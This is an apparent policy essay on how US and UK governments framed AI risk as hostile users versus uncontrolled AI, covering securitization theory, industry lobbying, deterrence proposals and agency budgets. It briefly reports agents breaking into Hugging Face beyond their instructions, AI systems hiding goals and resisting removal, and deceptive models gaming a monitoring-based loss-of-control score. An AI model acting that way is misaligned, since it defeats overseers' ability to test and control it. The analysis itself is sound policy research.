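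Governments do have agencies that guard against failures no enemy causes. Aviation and medicines regulators, for example, routinely require test results. So there was a model for regulating uncontrolled AI, but no agency had the job. Britain created one in 2023, with loss of control among its tasks. That work continued after the agency was renamed, which suggests that an agency's original task matters more than its name.

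Securitization theory, from international relations, describes how an issue becomes a security matter. A speaker with authority claims that something valuable, usually a country, faces a threat to its survival. If the audience accepts the claim, the government can take measures that ordinary politics wouldn't allow. The theory is about persuasion, so it applies whether or not the threat is real.

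Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to 25 American texts. They distinguished threat talk, which names an adversary and demands urgent action, from risk talk, which describes a more diffuse danger for regulators to manage. Of the passages they coded in a report by the NSCAI, 10.67 percent concerned militarization and 3.34 percent regulation. In Biden's 2023 executive order, the figures were 1.60 and 20.32 percent. They attributed the difference largely to mandates. The NSCAI, as a national security commission, looked for adversaries and identified China as one, mentioning it 696 times in the report.

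The theory also offers a reason why fear of an enemy tends to outweigh fear of a shared danger. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar, studied why states often fail to treat dangers to all of humanity as security matters. His dissertation abstract, reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, covers the attempt to control atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. He concluded that such efforts fail when the great powers fear "the Other" more than the shared danger. Disagreement about the danger may also matter. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarizes a paper on the atomic bomb, notes that people disagreed at the time about whether the bomb was an existential threat. AI researchers disagreed about AI in much the same way in 2023, and no test could settle the argument.

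But the theory fits AI badly in several ways. Its distinction between threats and risks doesn't match the distinction between hostile users and uncontrolled systems. Biden's order mostly used the language of risk but dealt in detail with misuse, while the 2023 statement on extinction used the language of threat but named no enemy. The theory also predicts extraordinary measures, and BIS used an ordinary licensing law. Some later versions of the theory include security measures carried out through routine administration, which better fits what BIS did.

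The theory has the most difficulty explaining why Americans often used the race with China to argue for less regulation. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. A government that declares a threat to national survival would normally claim new powers over the industry concerned, but Trump gave some up in January 2025. Defenders of the theory could reply that dropping safeguards was itself the extraordinary measure. That may be right, but if both more and fewer rules confirm the theory, it doesn't predict much.

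### A new administration and a suspect word

The last explanation is political. Trump's officials associated "AI safety" with censorship, and loss of control may have lost support as an issue because it carried the same label. If this was the main cause, the change should have begun in January 2025 and happened mostly in the United States.

Concern about censorship explains some of what happened in Washington, since Lutnick complained about censorship in the same statement that left out autonomy. But only seven weeks later, the AI Action Plan proposed research on controlling AI. The administration seems to have objected to rules about speech and bias, and officials perhaps dropped loss of control along with them by accident.

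The strongest evidence against this explanation comes from Britain, where a Labour government renamed its institute four months before Lutnick renamed his. Three days before the British change, Vice President JD Vance had warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, so ministers may have wanted to please Washington. But the institute kept testing for loss of control after the change.

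The American documents of 2024 are also evidence against this explanation. Biden's October memorandum called for no classified tests of autonomy, and the testing taskforce's November list didn't include it. Trump had won the election by then, but that is unlikely to explain the omission, since several agencies had to agree on the list. Biden was also president when the chip controls began. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found more threat talk in Trump's first term and more risk talk under Biden, but they call the pattern inconclusive, partly because one of Trump's 2020 orders was mostly about managing risk.

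### What the events of 2026 imply

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the measurability explanation by giving governments evidence that AI would act outside its instructions. As the explanation predicts, American agencies published a definition of a "control incident" in October. But the White House's August review still selected models only by their ability to hack, and more politicians reacted to a researcher's resignation than to the break-in, even though the resignation involved no measurement.

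One reason may be that the break-in showed agents can escape a test but didn't make that danger measurable. It didn't show how often they would escape or under what conditions, and there was no comparison group.

Researchers are trying to produce a number anyway. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes scoring a model on misaligned motive (M), the capability to do harm (C) and the ability to evade monitoring (E), and then multiplying the scores:

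LoC = M × C × E

A model that scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 would get 0.04. Multiplying makes sense because a model that lacks any one of the three is much less dangerous. For instance, people can still control a capable model with bad motives if it cannot hide its actions. But a model that is good at hiding might also hide its motive from the test. Its score for M would then be too low, and the most deceptive model could get a reassuringly low overall score. An uplift trial doesn't have this problem, as long as the participants are trying to succeed.

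The events of 2026 also change how well the other explanations hold up. Concern about uncontrolled AI returned while the rivalry with China was as strong as ever. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's claim in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rivalry evidently doesn't stop officials from worrying about loss of control, but it makes them reluctant to slow AI development in response. The political explanation is now weaker, because the administration that had dropped autonomy as a concern in 2025 was asking companies to report rogue behavior in 2026. The explanation based on existing agencies holds up best, because intelligence and cybersecurity officials took on the new danger, partly with methods they already used.

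The explanation based on existing agencies has the most support, since it helps explain the speed of the chip controls, the classified tests of 2024, the British institute's persistence and the response to the break-in. Rivalry with China comes second. It best explains the purpose of the chip controls and Congress's reluctance to regulate, but it explains little about Britain or about criminals. Measurability is third, because it helps explain why rules on misuse were more specific but not why governments with the same evidence made different choices. The change of administration is last, since it mainly explains American wording in the first half of 2025.

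The evidence can't fully separate the effect of a risk being easy to measure from the effect of an agency already being in place to handle it. The National Security Agency can test a model's hacking ability because it employs hackers, and the Department of Energy knows how to test for nuclear risks because it builds nuclear weapons. No American agency had comparable experience with AI that resists control, which is probably one reason the tests for it were poor. The British institute's example suggests that a government can hire staff before it has a way to measure the risk. The effects of rivalry with China and the change of administration are also hard to separate after January 2025, because Trump pushed for dominance over China and attacked Biden's safeguards in the same executive order.

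## Did AI companies and safety advocates encourage the change?

AI companies and some safety advocates encouraged policymakers to frame the danger as who uses AI, but they didn't start that framing. American officials had treated AI as a competition with China since at least 2021. By 2025, OpenAI and Google were citing that competition to argue against state regulation, and Anthropic was citing it to argue for tighter export controls. Several advocates who feared uncontrolled AI also proposed policies aimed mainly at rival countries. Public writing by these companies and advocates is much better evidence of what they argued than of why they argued it.

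### What three companies told the White House

President Trump's January 2025 order on AI "dominance" called for an action plan, and officials asked the public for ideas. The White House (2025) published more than 10,000 comments, only a tiny part of which came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their submissions are still worth comparing because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Less than two years later, only one bullet point in the three companies' 37 pages of comments was clearly about keeping AI systems under control.

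OpenAI (2025) relied heavily on competition with China to support its requests. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". He wanted the federal government to shield companies from state AI laws, and counted 781 state bills that year. In return, companies would voluntarily cooperate with federal testers. He also cited China in a dispute over copyright, writing that if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted works and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Copyright has little to do with misuse or loss of control, so here OpenAI was using the rivalry to support an ordinary commercial request.

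In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), Google named China only when discussing patents. It wrote that the United States was in "a global AI competition" and that policymakers had given "disproportionate attention to the risks". It also argued that developers should not be responsible for "misuse by customers or end users". This argument applies the wielder-centric framing to liability, making users responsible on the view that the danger comes from them. It doesn't help assign responsibility when there is no outside user to blame, as in OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

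Anthropic (2025) asked for more government involvement than the other two. It wanted to keep the US AI Safety Institute, and thought the law should require developers to test their models if evidence showed critical risks to national security. It reported that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious. Anthropic cited the *International AI Safety Report*, which has a section on loss of control, but only to support a point about biology and hacking. Its one bullet point on control came last in a list about protecting AI laboratories from spies and thieves, and proposed studying how to ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models".

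| Company | State AI laws | Federal testing | Chip exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Override those on the security of advanced models | Voluntary, with legal protection for companies that take part | Keep the limits on China and loosen those on friendly countries |
| Google | Override those on advanced models | Voluntary | "Balanced" controls that burden cloud companies less |
| Anthropic | No request to override them | Keep the institute, and require tests if the evidence warrants it | Tighten the controls and close loopholes |

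The three companies drew different chip policies from the same rivalry with China, and each policy suited the company's business. Google sells cloud computing abroad, and OpenAI wanted as much of the world as possible to build on American AI. Anthropic sells no chips and competes with Chinese developers who need them. It wanted to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and to lower the number of advanced chips that buyers in many countries could order without review, then 1,700. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) lists balanced export controls and the overriding of state laws among the common themes in the industry's submissions, which makes Anthropic the exception.

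The companies could have written about the danger from AI itself, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did. Its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) warned the same officials that AI systems would plausibly end up with "unintended and/or malign goals", hide them, and resist attempts to remove them. But some safety advocates focused on who uses AI, as the companies had. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the group that had organized the extinction statement. Its *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* urged the country to "stay ahead in the race to build a world-changing technology".

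It is hard to tell how much the submissions mattered. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute to compare American AI with that of adversaries and check foreign models for backdoors. Less than three months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the renamed institute both tasks. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* says many of the final plan's recommendations "reflect" Anthropic's own. But among 10,000 comments, some were bound to resemble whatever the government did, and officials worried about China could have thought of checking for backdoors themselves. All three companies also repeated the word "dominance" from Trump's order near the start of their submissions, so they were at least partly repeating the administration's own views.

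### How a safety rule comes to look like surrender

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri explains why this language is so useful to companies. Legislators can normally weigh a rule's benefits against its drawbacks and settle on a compromise. Once they see AI as a contest for national survival, any rule that slows American companies seems to help the enemy. Leniency becomes "the only patriotic option", and legislators who want the rule have to defend their loyalty as well as the rule itself.

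Abiri points out that the argument for leniency depends on three assumptions: that a lead in AI will last, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that the extra speed adds more to security than the rules would. Abiri rejects all three. The security language discourages legislators from examining these assumptions, since few people want to discuss compliance costs when the country's survival is supposedly at stake.

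Abiri's account fits OpenAI's submission well, but not Anthropic's. Abiri quotes Anthropic as wanting to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment" and presents this as a request for less regulation. In the submission, Anthropic was referring to barriers that keep federal agencies from using AI, such as slow purchasing rules. Anthropic also asked for tighter export controls and possibly mandatory tests, so it was using security language to argue for some regulation.

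The companies also had evidence that the rivalry was real. In a later submission, from October 2025, OpenAI reported that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States. This is an advantage because AI data centers need a lot of electricity, although most of China's new capacity presumably serves homes and factories. Abiri's figures also support the companies. The performance gap between American and Chinese AI fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. Abiri takes this as proof that no lead lasts, while a company can take it as proof that China is close behind. Both readings are reasonable. But a close race doesn't show that state safety laws would make the United States lose it, and OpenAI said only that they "could" impose burdensome requirements.

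### Intention and inference

Abiri believes that companies use this rhetoric strategically, but infers this mostly from public statements. The article's best direct evidence is older and concerns a different subject. In notes prepared for a 2018 Senate hearing on privacy, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The notes show that he planned to use China as a defense against antitrust law years before ChatGPT, but not that he disbelieved the argument. In August 2026, as Rendall and colleagues note, he was still recommending actions that "slow geopolitical rivals", which he could have done just as easily because he believed in them as because they were convenient.

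Anthropic's concern about China seems to be more than an attempt to please Trump, because the company voiced it well before the 2024 election. Abiri quotes written testimony from July 2023, under President Biden, in which Dario Amodei said that a pause in American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". However, Anthropic said almost nothing in 2025 about loss of control, and that may have been an adaptation to the new president.

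OpenAI is more suspect. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked senators to license powerful models, but in March 2025 his company asked for voluntary testing and protection from state laws. It also made its case about China to the public in an opinion piece for Fox News. Altman may have changed his mind, or he may have seen that a new administration would accept less regulation. Public submissions don't show which. Lobbying disclosures could show what a company spent and which bills it lobbied on, but private messages or candid memoirs would be better evidence of what its leaders believed.

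### Aschenbrenner's lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays about superintelligence. One chapter, "The Free World Must Prevail", gives the best-known argument that people worried about controlling AI should want the United States to build superintelligence first.

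Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could pack decades of military progress into a few years, so that a lead of a year or two would be as decisive as the American-led coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology was in the Gulf War of 1991. That lead let the coalition defeat a dug-in Iraqi army of similar size in a ground war of 100 hours. He also thought China could catch up by building power plants faster and stealing American algorithms.

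Aschenbrenner also argued that a large lead would let the United States "cash in" some of it for alignment work. He expected AI systems to start improving AI very quickly, before anyone knew how to control the result. A country might then need to pause for six months to make sure the systems were safe. A country with a two-year lead could do that and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall four months behind, so he expected it to keep going and accept the danger.

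The premise is system-centric because the AI could go wrong even in American hands. The policies are mostly wielder-centric: securing laboratories against Chinese spies, keeping the largest data centers out of dictatorships, and building AI for American defense. He thought hopes for a safety treaty were "fanciful" because either side could secretly break it and win. He argued that the United States should offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win.

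A weakness in Aschenbrenner's argument is that nothing makes the leading country use its lead to slow down. The fear of China that justified building the lead would also be a reason not to give up six months of it. The country would need to know how far ahead it was, which is difficult if its rival works in secret. Aschenbrenner could rightly answer that a country with a comfortable lead at least has the choice. But his readers in government could easily take up the call to win and forget that the lead was meant to allow time for caution.

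His concern about national security was also real, not just a cover for concern about control. He wrote that, judging by history, the greatest existential risk from AGI was new means of mass death, which is a fear about weapons. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same ideas. That gave him a financial reason to promote them, but someone who sincerely believed them would probably want to invest too.

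Some of the strongest criticism of Aschenbrenner came from other people concerned about safety. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on Nathan Sears's work on why states neglect dangers to all of humanity. It argues that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the dangerous race he claimed only to describe. This is plausible, but the race framing predates his essay.

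### Deterring a rival from losing control

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI as three threats to national security. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, at the time.

Their account of the third is as alarming as anything in the 2023 open letters. They imagine an AI system that does research 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They write that if people let such a process run at full speed, "losing control is highly likely and the default".

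Their main remedy is for governments to deter one another from rushing toward superintelligence by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it can dominate its rivals, and one that loses control endangers everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project in either case, first through covert cyberattacks on the training and in the extreme by bombing the data center. If every country knows this, none should dare to rush. The proposal also includes agreed steps of escalation, some openness about data centers, and building those centers far from cities, all to keep the standoff stable.

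This threat merges the two framings unusually completely, because it works whichever danger the rival fears. But it acts on governments and does nothing to make an AI system controllable. The other two parts of the strategy are keeping chips and dangerous models from terrorists, and strengthening the economy and the military. Loss of control has its own section among the remedies, but under nonproliferation. In their summary, Hendrycks and colleagues describe the nonproliferation measures only as ways to "detect and prevent malicious use". An official who read only the summary would learn that uncontrolled AI was a reason for deterrence, but not that anyone needed to work on controlling it.

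Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is fairly sympathetic to deterrence but doubts that it could do more than slow AI down. If data centers became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and colleagues are also a counterexample to Abiri's claim, since they used security language to argue for restraint. They dismissed the hands-off approach to AI as neither credible nor coherent. They also opposed the Manhattan Project for AGI that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended, arguing that China would not wait for it to succeed. For Schmidt, this was a change of emphasis. His commission had barely mentioned general AI, and four years later he warned that a race could end in human extinction. His concern about uncontrolled AI had grown while he continued to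 treat AI as a national security issue.

### Did safety language help the military?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that companies and "AI safety" organizations used both the race with China and speculative talk of extinction to speed up military use of AI, compromising real safety. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

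Khlaaf and Myers West start from how engineers use the word "safety". Before anyone builds a nuclear plant, a society decides how much risk it will accept, ideally through elected representatives and regulators. Engineers must then show that the plant, in its particular setting, stays below that limit. Under the strictest standard that Khlaaf and Myers West describe, a safety system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies instead promise that a model won't undermine its safeguards or cause a catastrophe, without giving a number or saying where the model will operate. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". A military buyer may hear "safety case" or "red-teaming" and wrongly assume that a system has passed the usual tests.

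They think the new vocabulary also made safety easier to dismiss. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and praised "reliable power plants" in the next sentence. Power plants are reliable largely because of safety engineering. They argue that Vance could mock the word "safety" because AI companies had separated it from its engineering meaning.

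If Khlaaf and Myers West are right, fear of AI itself and fear of China worked together rather than competing, since the prospect of all-powerful AI made it seem urgent for the American military to have it first. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives this view some support, because it calls AI-enabled weapons "increasingly essential". But it also argues that people should keep meaningful control over military command, and that governments should keep the risk of losing control of AI near three in a million. That was the highest chance of igniting the atmosphere that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept before the first atomic test. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably object that three authors have no right to choose the number for everyone.

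Khlaaf and Myers West have better evidence that words were misused than that the misuse had effects. They show that the Pentagon's experiments with AI models departed from its traditional testing, but not that safety advocates caused the departure. The NSCAI had already urged faster adoption on military grounds. They also allow that the weakening of standards may be inadvertent, which is a much milder charge than co-option.

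Advocates could reply that officials would not have listened without the national security framing. Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar but stronger claim when they called a national security lens the "most effective framework" for AI's challenges. They meant that it was the right way to understand the problem.

The reply is most convincing for Washington in 2025, when officials distrusted the word "safety". It is less convincing as a general rule, because officials listened to eminent scientists in 2023 and to a resigning researcher in 2026, whose warnings did not depend on China. The security framing also let officials accept only part of the message, as Nathaniel Moran did with Mark Beall's warning at the House China committee.

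## Which safety measures received public money?

In the United States, public money for addressing AI dangers went mostly to measures against hostile users, above all export controls. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave $235 million to BIS, the agency that enforces those controls, and allowed up to $10 million for CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models. The gap is weaker evidence of priorities than it looks, because BIS does much besides AI and CAISI also tests mostly for misuse. In Britain, an institute that had just added "security" to its name went on to fund research on controlling AI. Officials' ideas of the danger seem to have influenced the purpose of the funding more than the amount.

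### Requests, authorizations and appropriations

An American president can only request money. An authorization from Congress sets a program's duties and suggests an amount, but the program gets no money until Congress also appropriates it in a spending law. The agency then obligates the money by hiring people and signing contracts. Each fiscal year starts the previous October, so fiscal 2026 began in October 2025.

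These steps can produce very different numbers, so counting a request as spending can show a cut that never happened. President Trump's proposals for 2026 would have cut science agencies by between 24 and 57 percent, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Congress rejected the proposals and gave the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, $8.75 billion. Trump signed the bill on January 23, 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

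The 2027 figures call for the same caution, because Congress had not adopted any of them by early December 2026. The House committee reported its bill in May, but the Senate committee's version was still a draft on November 12 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). A stopgap law was due to expire on December 11, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described funding levels as unsettled. Stopgaps usually continue the previous year's rate, with exceptions. In August, Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026) reported that the Senate's version had added some exceptions that Trump wanted.

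| Recipient | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (not settled) | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, all work | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million requested and in the House bill; $414.2 million in the Senate draft | Hostile users |
| BIS enforcement | – | $122 million | $301 million requested | Hostile users |
| NIST, all AI work | $51 million | $56 million | $73 million requested | Both, plus ordinary reliability |
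| CAISI, within NIST's AI work | – | Up to $10 million | $27 million requested; $20 million a year in an authorization bill | Mostly hostile users |
| NSF, all sciences | – | $8.75 billion | $4 billion requested; $7 billion in the House bill | Neither |

Some of these figures differ slightly between documents. Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI in 2026, and NIST's table gives $56 million. Congress capped CAISI's share at $10 million, while NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives the center's existing base as $11 million. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST budget officers Gates and Szakal (2026), puts the 2027 request for CAISI at $28 million instead of $27 million, apparently because they counted about $1 million of inflation and similar adjustments as part of the increase.

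Appropriated money can also go unspent. NIST obligated only $38.2 million of its $51 million for AI in 2025, and filled the equivalent of 67 of its 81 full-time posts. It planned to obligate $70 million in 2026, more than Congress gave it that year, evidently by using the leftover money. Obligations for federal work on AI measurement would therefore nearly double between the two years, although appropriations rose by only a tenth.

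### What CAISI would do with more money

NIST wanted the extra money for CAISI mainly to test for threats from people and from China. About $11 million would pay for quick tests of American and foreign systems for abilities, weaknesses and any threat to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". NIST lists cyber, chemical and biological threats and also wants to analyze advanced Chinese models, but it does not mention systems that evade control.

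The request would add 34 posts to NIST's AI program. Five are for scientists who evaluate AI and two are for senior specialists in offensive hacking, but none of the job titles mentions alignment or control. Titles are weak evidence, since someone hired to evaluate AI could test for deception or hacking. NIST would judge success by the number of reports on advanced models, eight in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. A report on the security of a Chinese chatbot would count the same as one on whether an American model deceives its testers. In any case, the center had stopped publishing its research by November.

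AI was the only program that NIST asked to expand. It proposed cutting its work on biotechnology by 35 percent and on cybersecurity by about 5 percent. These cuts suggest that fear of biological and cyber misuse did not shape NIST's whole budget, although both programs mainly serve industry. The agency's total budget would fall from $1.85 billion to $854 million, but about two-thirds of that drop comes from ending one-time projects that members of Congress had added for 2026.

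In June, the House Science Committee separately considered CAISI's funding when it took up the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The bill, by Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who later helped introduce the FRONTIER Act, would give the center a basis in law and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Even if Congress appropriated the full amount, the center would receive less in 2027 than Trump had requested.

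Obernolte also offered an amendment to raise the authorized amount to $100 million, and another to let the center hire as many technical experts as its work required. His original text allowed only 15 under special hiring and pay rules. He withdrew both amendments without a committee vote, which members often do to make a point or to keep negotiating.

Members were more willing to add duties than money. According to the House Science Committee, they agreed by voice vote to include research on interpretability and to have the center track trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. Both additions are system-centric, and the committee adopted them before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. It then approved the bill 29 to 0. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) noted that the bill was partly meant to authorize funding for the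 center, but none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### Why the ratio between BIS and CAISI misleads

No single spending ratio measures how much the United States values keeping chips from China relative to testing AI, because the result depends heavily on which budgets are compared. BIS's $235 million is 23.5 times CAISI's ceiling of $10 million, while BIS enforcement alone received about 12 times that ceiling. All of BIS received about four times as much as all of NIST's AI work, some of which also concerns safety.

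The largest figure is the most misleading because much of BIS's work has little to do with AI. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the agency, described that work to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, lists more than a dozen investigations that can lead to tariffs on goods such as steel, copper and lumber, and asks for another $20 million to fund the investigations. BIS also administers a rule that bans adversaries' software from American passenger cars. Even in export enforcement, one of the largest recent penalties, $36 million, came from a Bosch case about small electronic parts and car software. Kessler gave no separate figure for AI chips.

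The agency is also much older than CAISI, and Congress would have had to pay for its licensing staff and inspectors even if nobody had worried about advanced AI.

Policing costs more than testing because it takes many more people. The cost per person appears to be similar. The 2027 request would add $179 million and 370 posts to BIS enforcement, or about $484,000 per post. It would add $16.1 million and 34 posts to NIST's AI program for CAISI's work, or about $472,000 per post. These averages cover pay, equipment, contracts and other costs. BIS wants to raise the number of its officers abroad from 25 to 65 because smugglers secretly move chips through shell companies in several countries. Developers, by contrast, bring their models to CAISI voluntarily, and Obernolte's bill would explicitly deny the center any power to make or enforce rules.

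Enforcement also raises more money than a testing center can. Kessler told the committee that BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. That was more than the agency's budget for the year. A legislator could find that attractive without fearing China more than uncontrolled AI.

The most basic problem with the ratio is that it mainly compares spending on two ways of dealing with hostile users, rather than spending on the two dangers, because CAISI's stated work is mostly about hacking, weapons and Chinese models. A better comparison would be between BIS spending and American spending on research into controlling AI, but no budget line isolates that research.

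The administration asked to increase CAISI's budget by about 145 percent in 2027 and BIS's enforcement budget by 147 percent, so officials wanted to expand testing and enforcement at nearly the same rate. Enforcement would still get 11 times as much of the new money because its budget was already much larger.

### Research on controllable AI

Spending on research into reliable or controllable AI is better evidence of how concerned policymakers were about AI itself than CAISI's budget is. These programs are harder to find, and their sums cover different periods, so the table lists the amounts funders announced instead of annual spending.

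| Program | Country | Announced | Amount | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | US | 2023 | Up to $20 million | NSF, with private philanthropy |
| Safeguarded AI | UK | 2024 | £59 million | Advanced Research and Invention Agency |
| Alignment Project | UK | July 2025 | £15 million, later over £27 million | AISI, other public bodies, philanthropy and companies |
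| Interpretability, control and robustness | US | July 2025 | No amount in the AI Action Plan | DARPA, with CAISI and NSF |

NSF's program funded academic research on the safety of systems that learn from data. Open Philanthropy, which also paid for AI policy fellows in Congress, helped fund it. The second and last application deadline was in January 2024, a year before Trump returned to office, so the change of administration can't explain why the program took no more applications.

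DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, has long paid for work on dependable AI. One of its current programs, AI Quantified, funds research into mathematical ways to guarantee what a system can and can't do. Another, SABER, tests whether an enemy could deceive or corrupt AI on the battlefield. AI Quantified might help people control a misaligned system, but SABER is about hostile users. Adding up every DARPA program with "robust" or "assured" in its title would therefore overstate what the United States spends on preventing loss of control. The AI Action Plan proposed a more closely related program in 2025 but didn't specify an amount, so the proposal is evidence of interest rather than spending.

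Britain's largest sum came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds research with a high risk of failure. Its Safeguarded AI program started from the idea that a developer should be able to prove mathematically, within stated limits, that an AI system's actions are safe. This aim is system-centric because such a proof would be useful even if the user meant well.

### AISI and the Alignment Project

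AISI says its budget is £66 million a year, roughly eight times CAISI's ceiling for 2026, even though Britain's economy is much smaller than America's. The British government initially gave the institute's predecessor, a task force set up in 2023, £100 million. The same annual budget covers AISI's work on hacking, weapons, crime and loss of control. Ministers gave the criminal misuse team no budget of its own when they announced it in February 2025, so its cost can't be compared with the cost of research on control.

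The Alignment Project is easier to classify because it funds research on keeping advanced AI systems doing what people intend. AISI launched it with £15 million in July 2025, five months after the renaming. Its subjects range from interpretability and AI control to mathematics and economics. For example, researchers can use computational complexity theory to study how a weaker judge could check the work of a much stronger AI. Such work doesn't fit easily under "demonstrable risks", the standard Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set for CAISI a month before the launch.

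By February 2026 the project had over £27 million for 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. Only part of this came from British taxpayers. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other backers included Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian government's AI safety institute.

According to a later update on the project's site, a similar round in 2026 was unlikely, so the funding looks more like a single large expense than a lasting budget. This doesn't show that ministers had lost interest, since AISI would have 60 new projects to supervise and could reasonably want to see some results before funding more. A second round would be better evidence of lasting commitment than the first, because agencies find it easier to announce a program than to keep paying for it.

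A government that relies on money from OpenAI and Anthropic for a public program may hesitate to fund research that could show the systems they sell to be unsafe. But AISI ran the competition. Much of the danger would also come from the companies' own models, so making them pay for some of the research is at least as fair as making taxpayers pay for all of it.

### Did the framing cause the allocation?

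If officials' descriptions of the danger determined what they funded, spending should have shifted soon after the descriptions changed. Countries that adopted similar language should have funded similar work, and an institute that officials had redirected to focus on threats from criminals and hostile states should not have started funding alignment research.

The timing gives the idea only partial support. The restrictions on chip sales to China date from October 2022, but Congress gave BIS the same $191 million in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and did not raise the amount to $235 million until January 2026. Members of both parties often talked about the race with China during those years, so talk alone evidently did not increase the agency's funding.

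Workload explains the delay better. Once the government had restricted chips, BIS had to find people who evaded the restrictions. Kessler said its enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. Federal prosecutors revealed that smugglers had taken billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips into China, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cited this when it urged Congress to approve the 2027 increase. ARI (2026) called export controls "an indispensable tool of American statecraft". The framing therefore led to the funding indirectly, by helping to produce restrictions that created work Congress eventually had to fund.

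CAISI's budget does not fit well with the idea that funding followed framing. Congress allowed the center up to $10 million in March 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, and up to $10 million again after the Trump administration renamed it and narrowed its stated tasks. The renaming may still have changed what the center spent the money on. The larger request for 2027, however, came only after the change in language, and its stated purposes closely match the new language.

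President Biden's budget for 2025 requested $65 million for the Commerce Department to carry out his executive order on AI, including the work of the US AI Safety Institute. Congress extended existing funding instead of passing a normal spending bill for that year, so this plan to spend more on a broader mandate was not funded. That offers limited support for the displacement hypothesis, because the $65 million would have covered many things besides loss of control, and Congress's failure to write a new budget affected the whole government.

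The incidents of 2026 can't settle the question yet. Trump's request and the House bill both came before the July break-in. The Senate draft came after it, but the highlights in the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, include money for BIS and don't mention controlling AI. The first regular budget the White House can write entirely after the break-in is for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027. A change in concern that began in the summer of 2026 may therefore take more than a year to show up in appropriations.

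The contrast between the two countries is harder to explain by framing, because their language shifted in the same way but their spending differed. After both governments had renamed their institutes, Britain launched the Alignment Project, while the United States proposed a research program without specifying an amount and requested money for CAISI without mentioning control.

The countries differ in other ways too. AISI already had a large budget and staff who studied alignment, so it could start a grant program without asking Parliament for a new agency. CAISI had no such budget or staff. A British government with a majority can also usually get its budget passed, whereas an American administration has to bargain with Congress. The contrast shows that security language doesn't prevent a government from funding alignment research, but it can't isolate how much the language matters.

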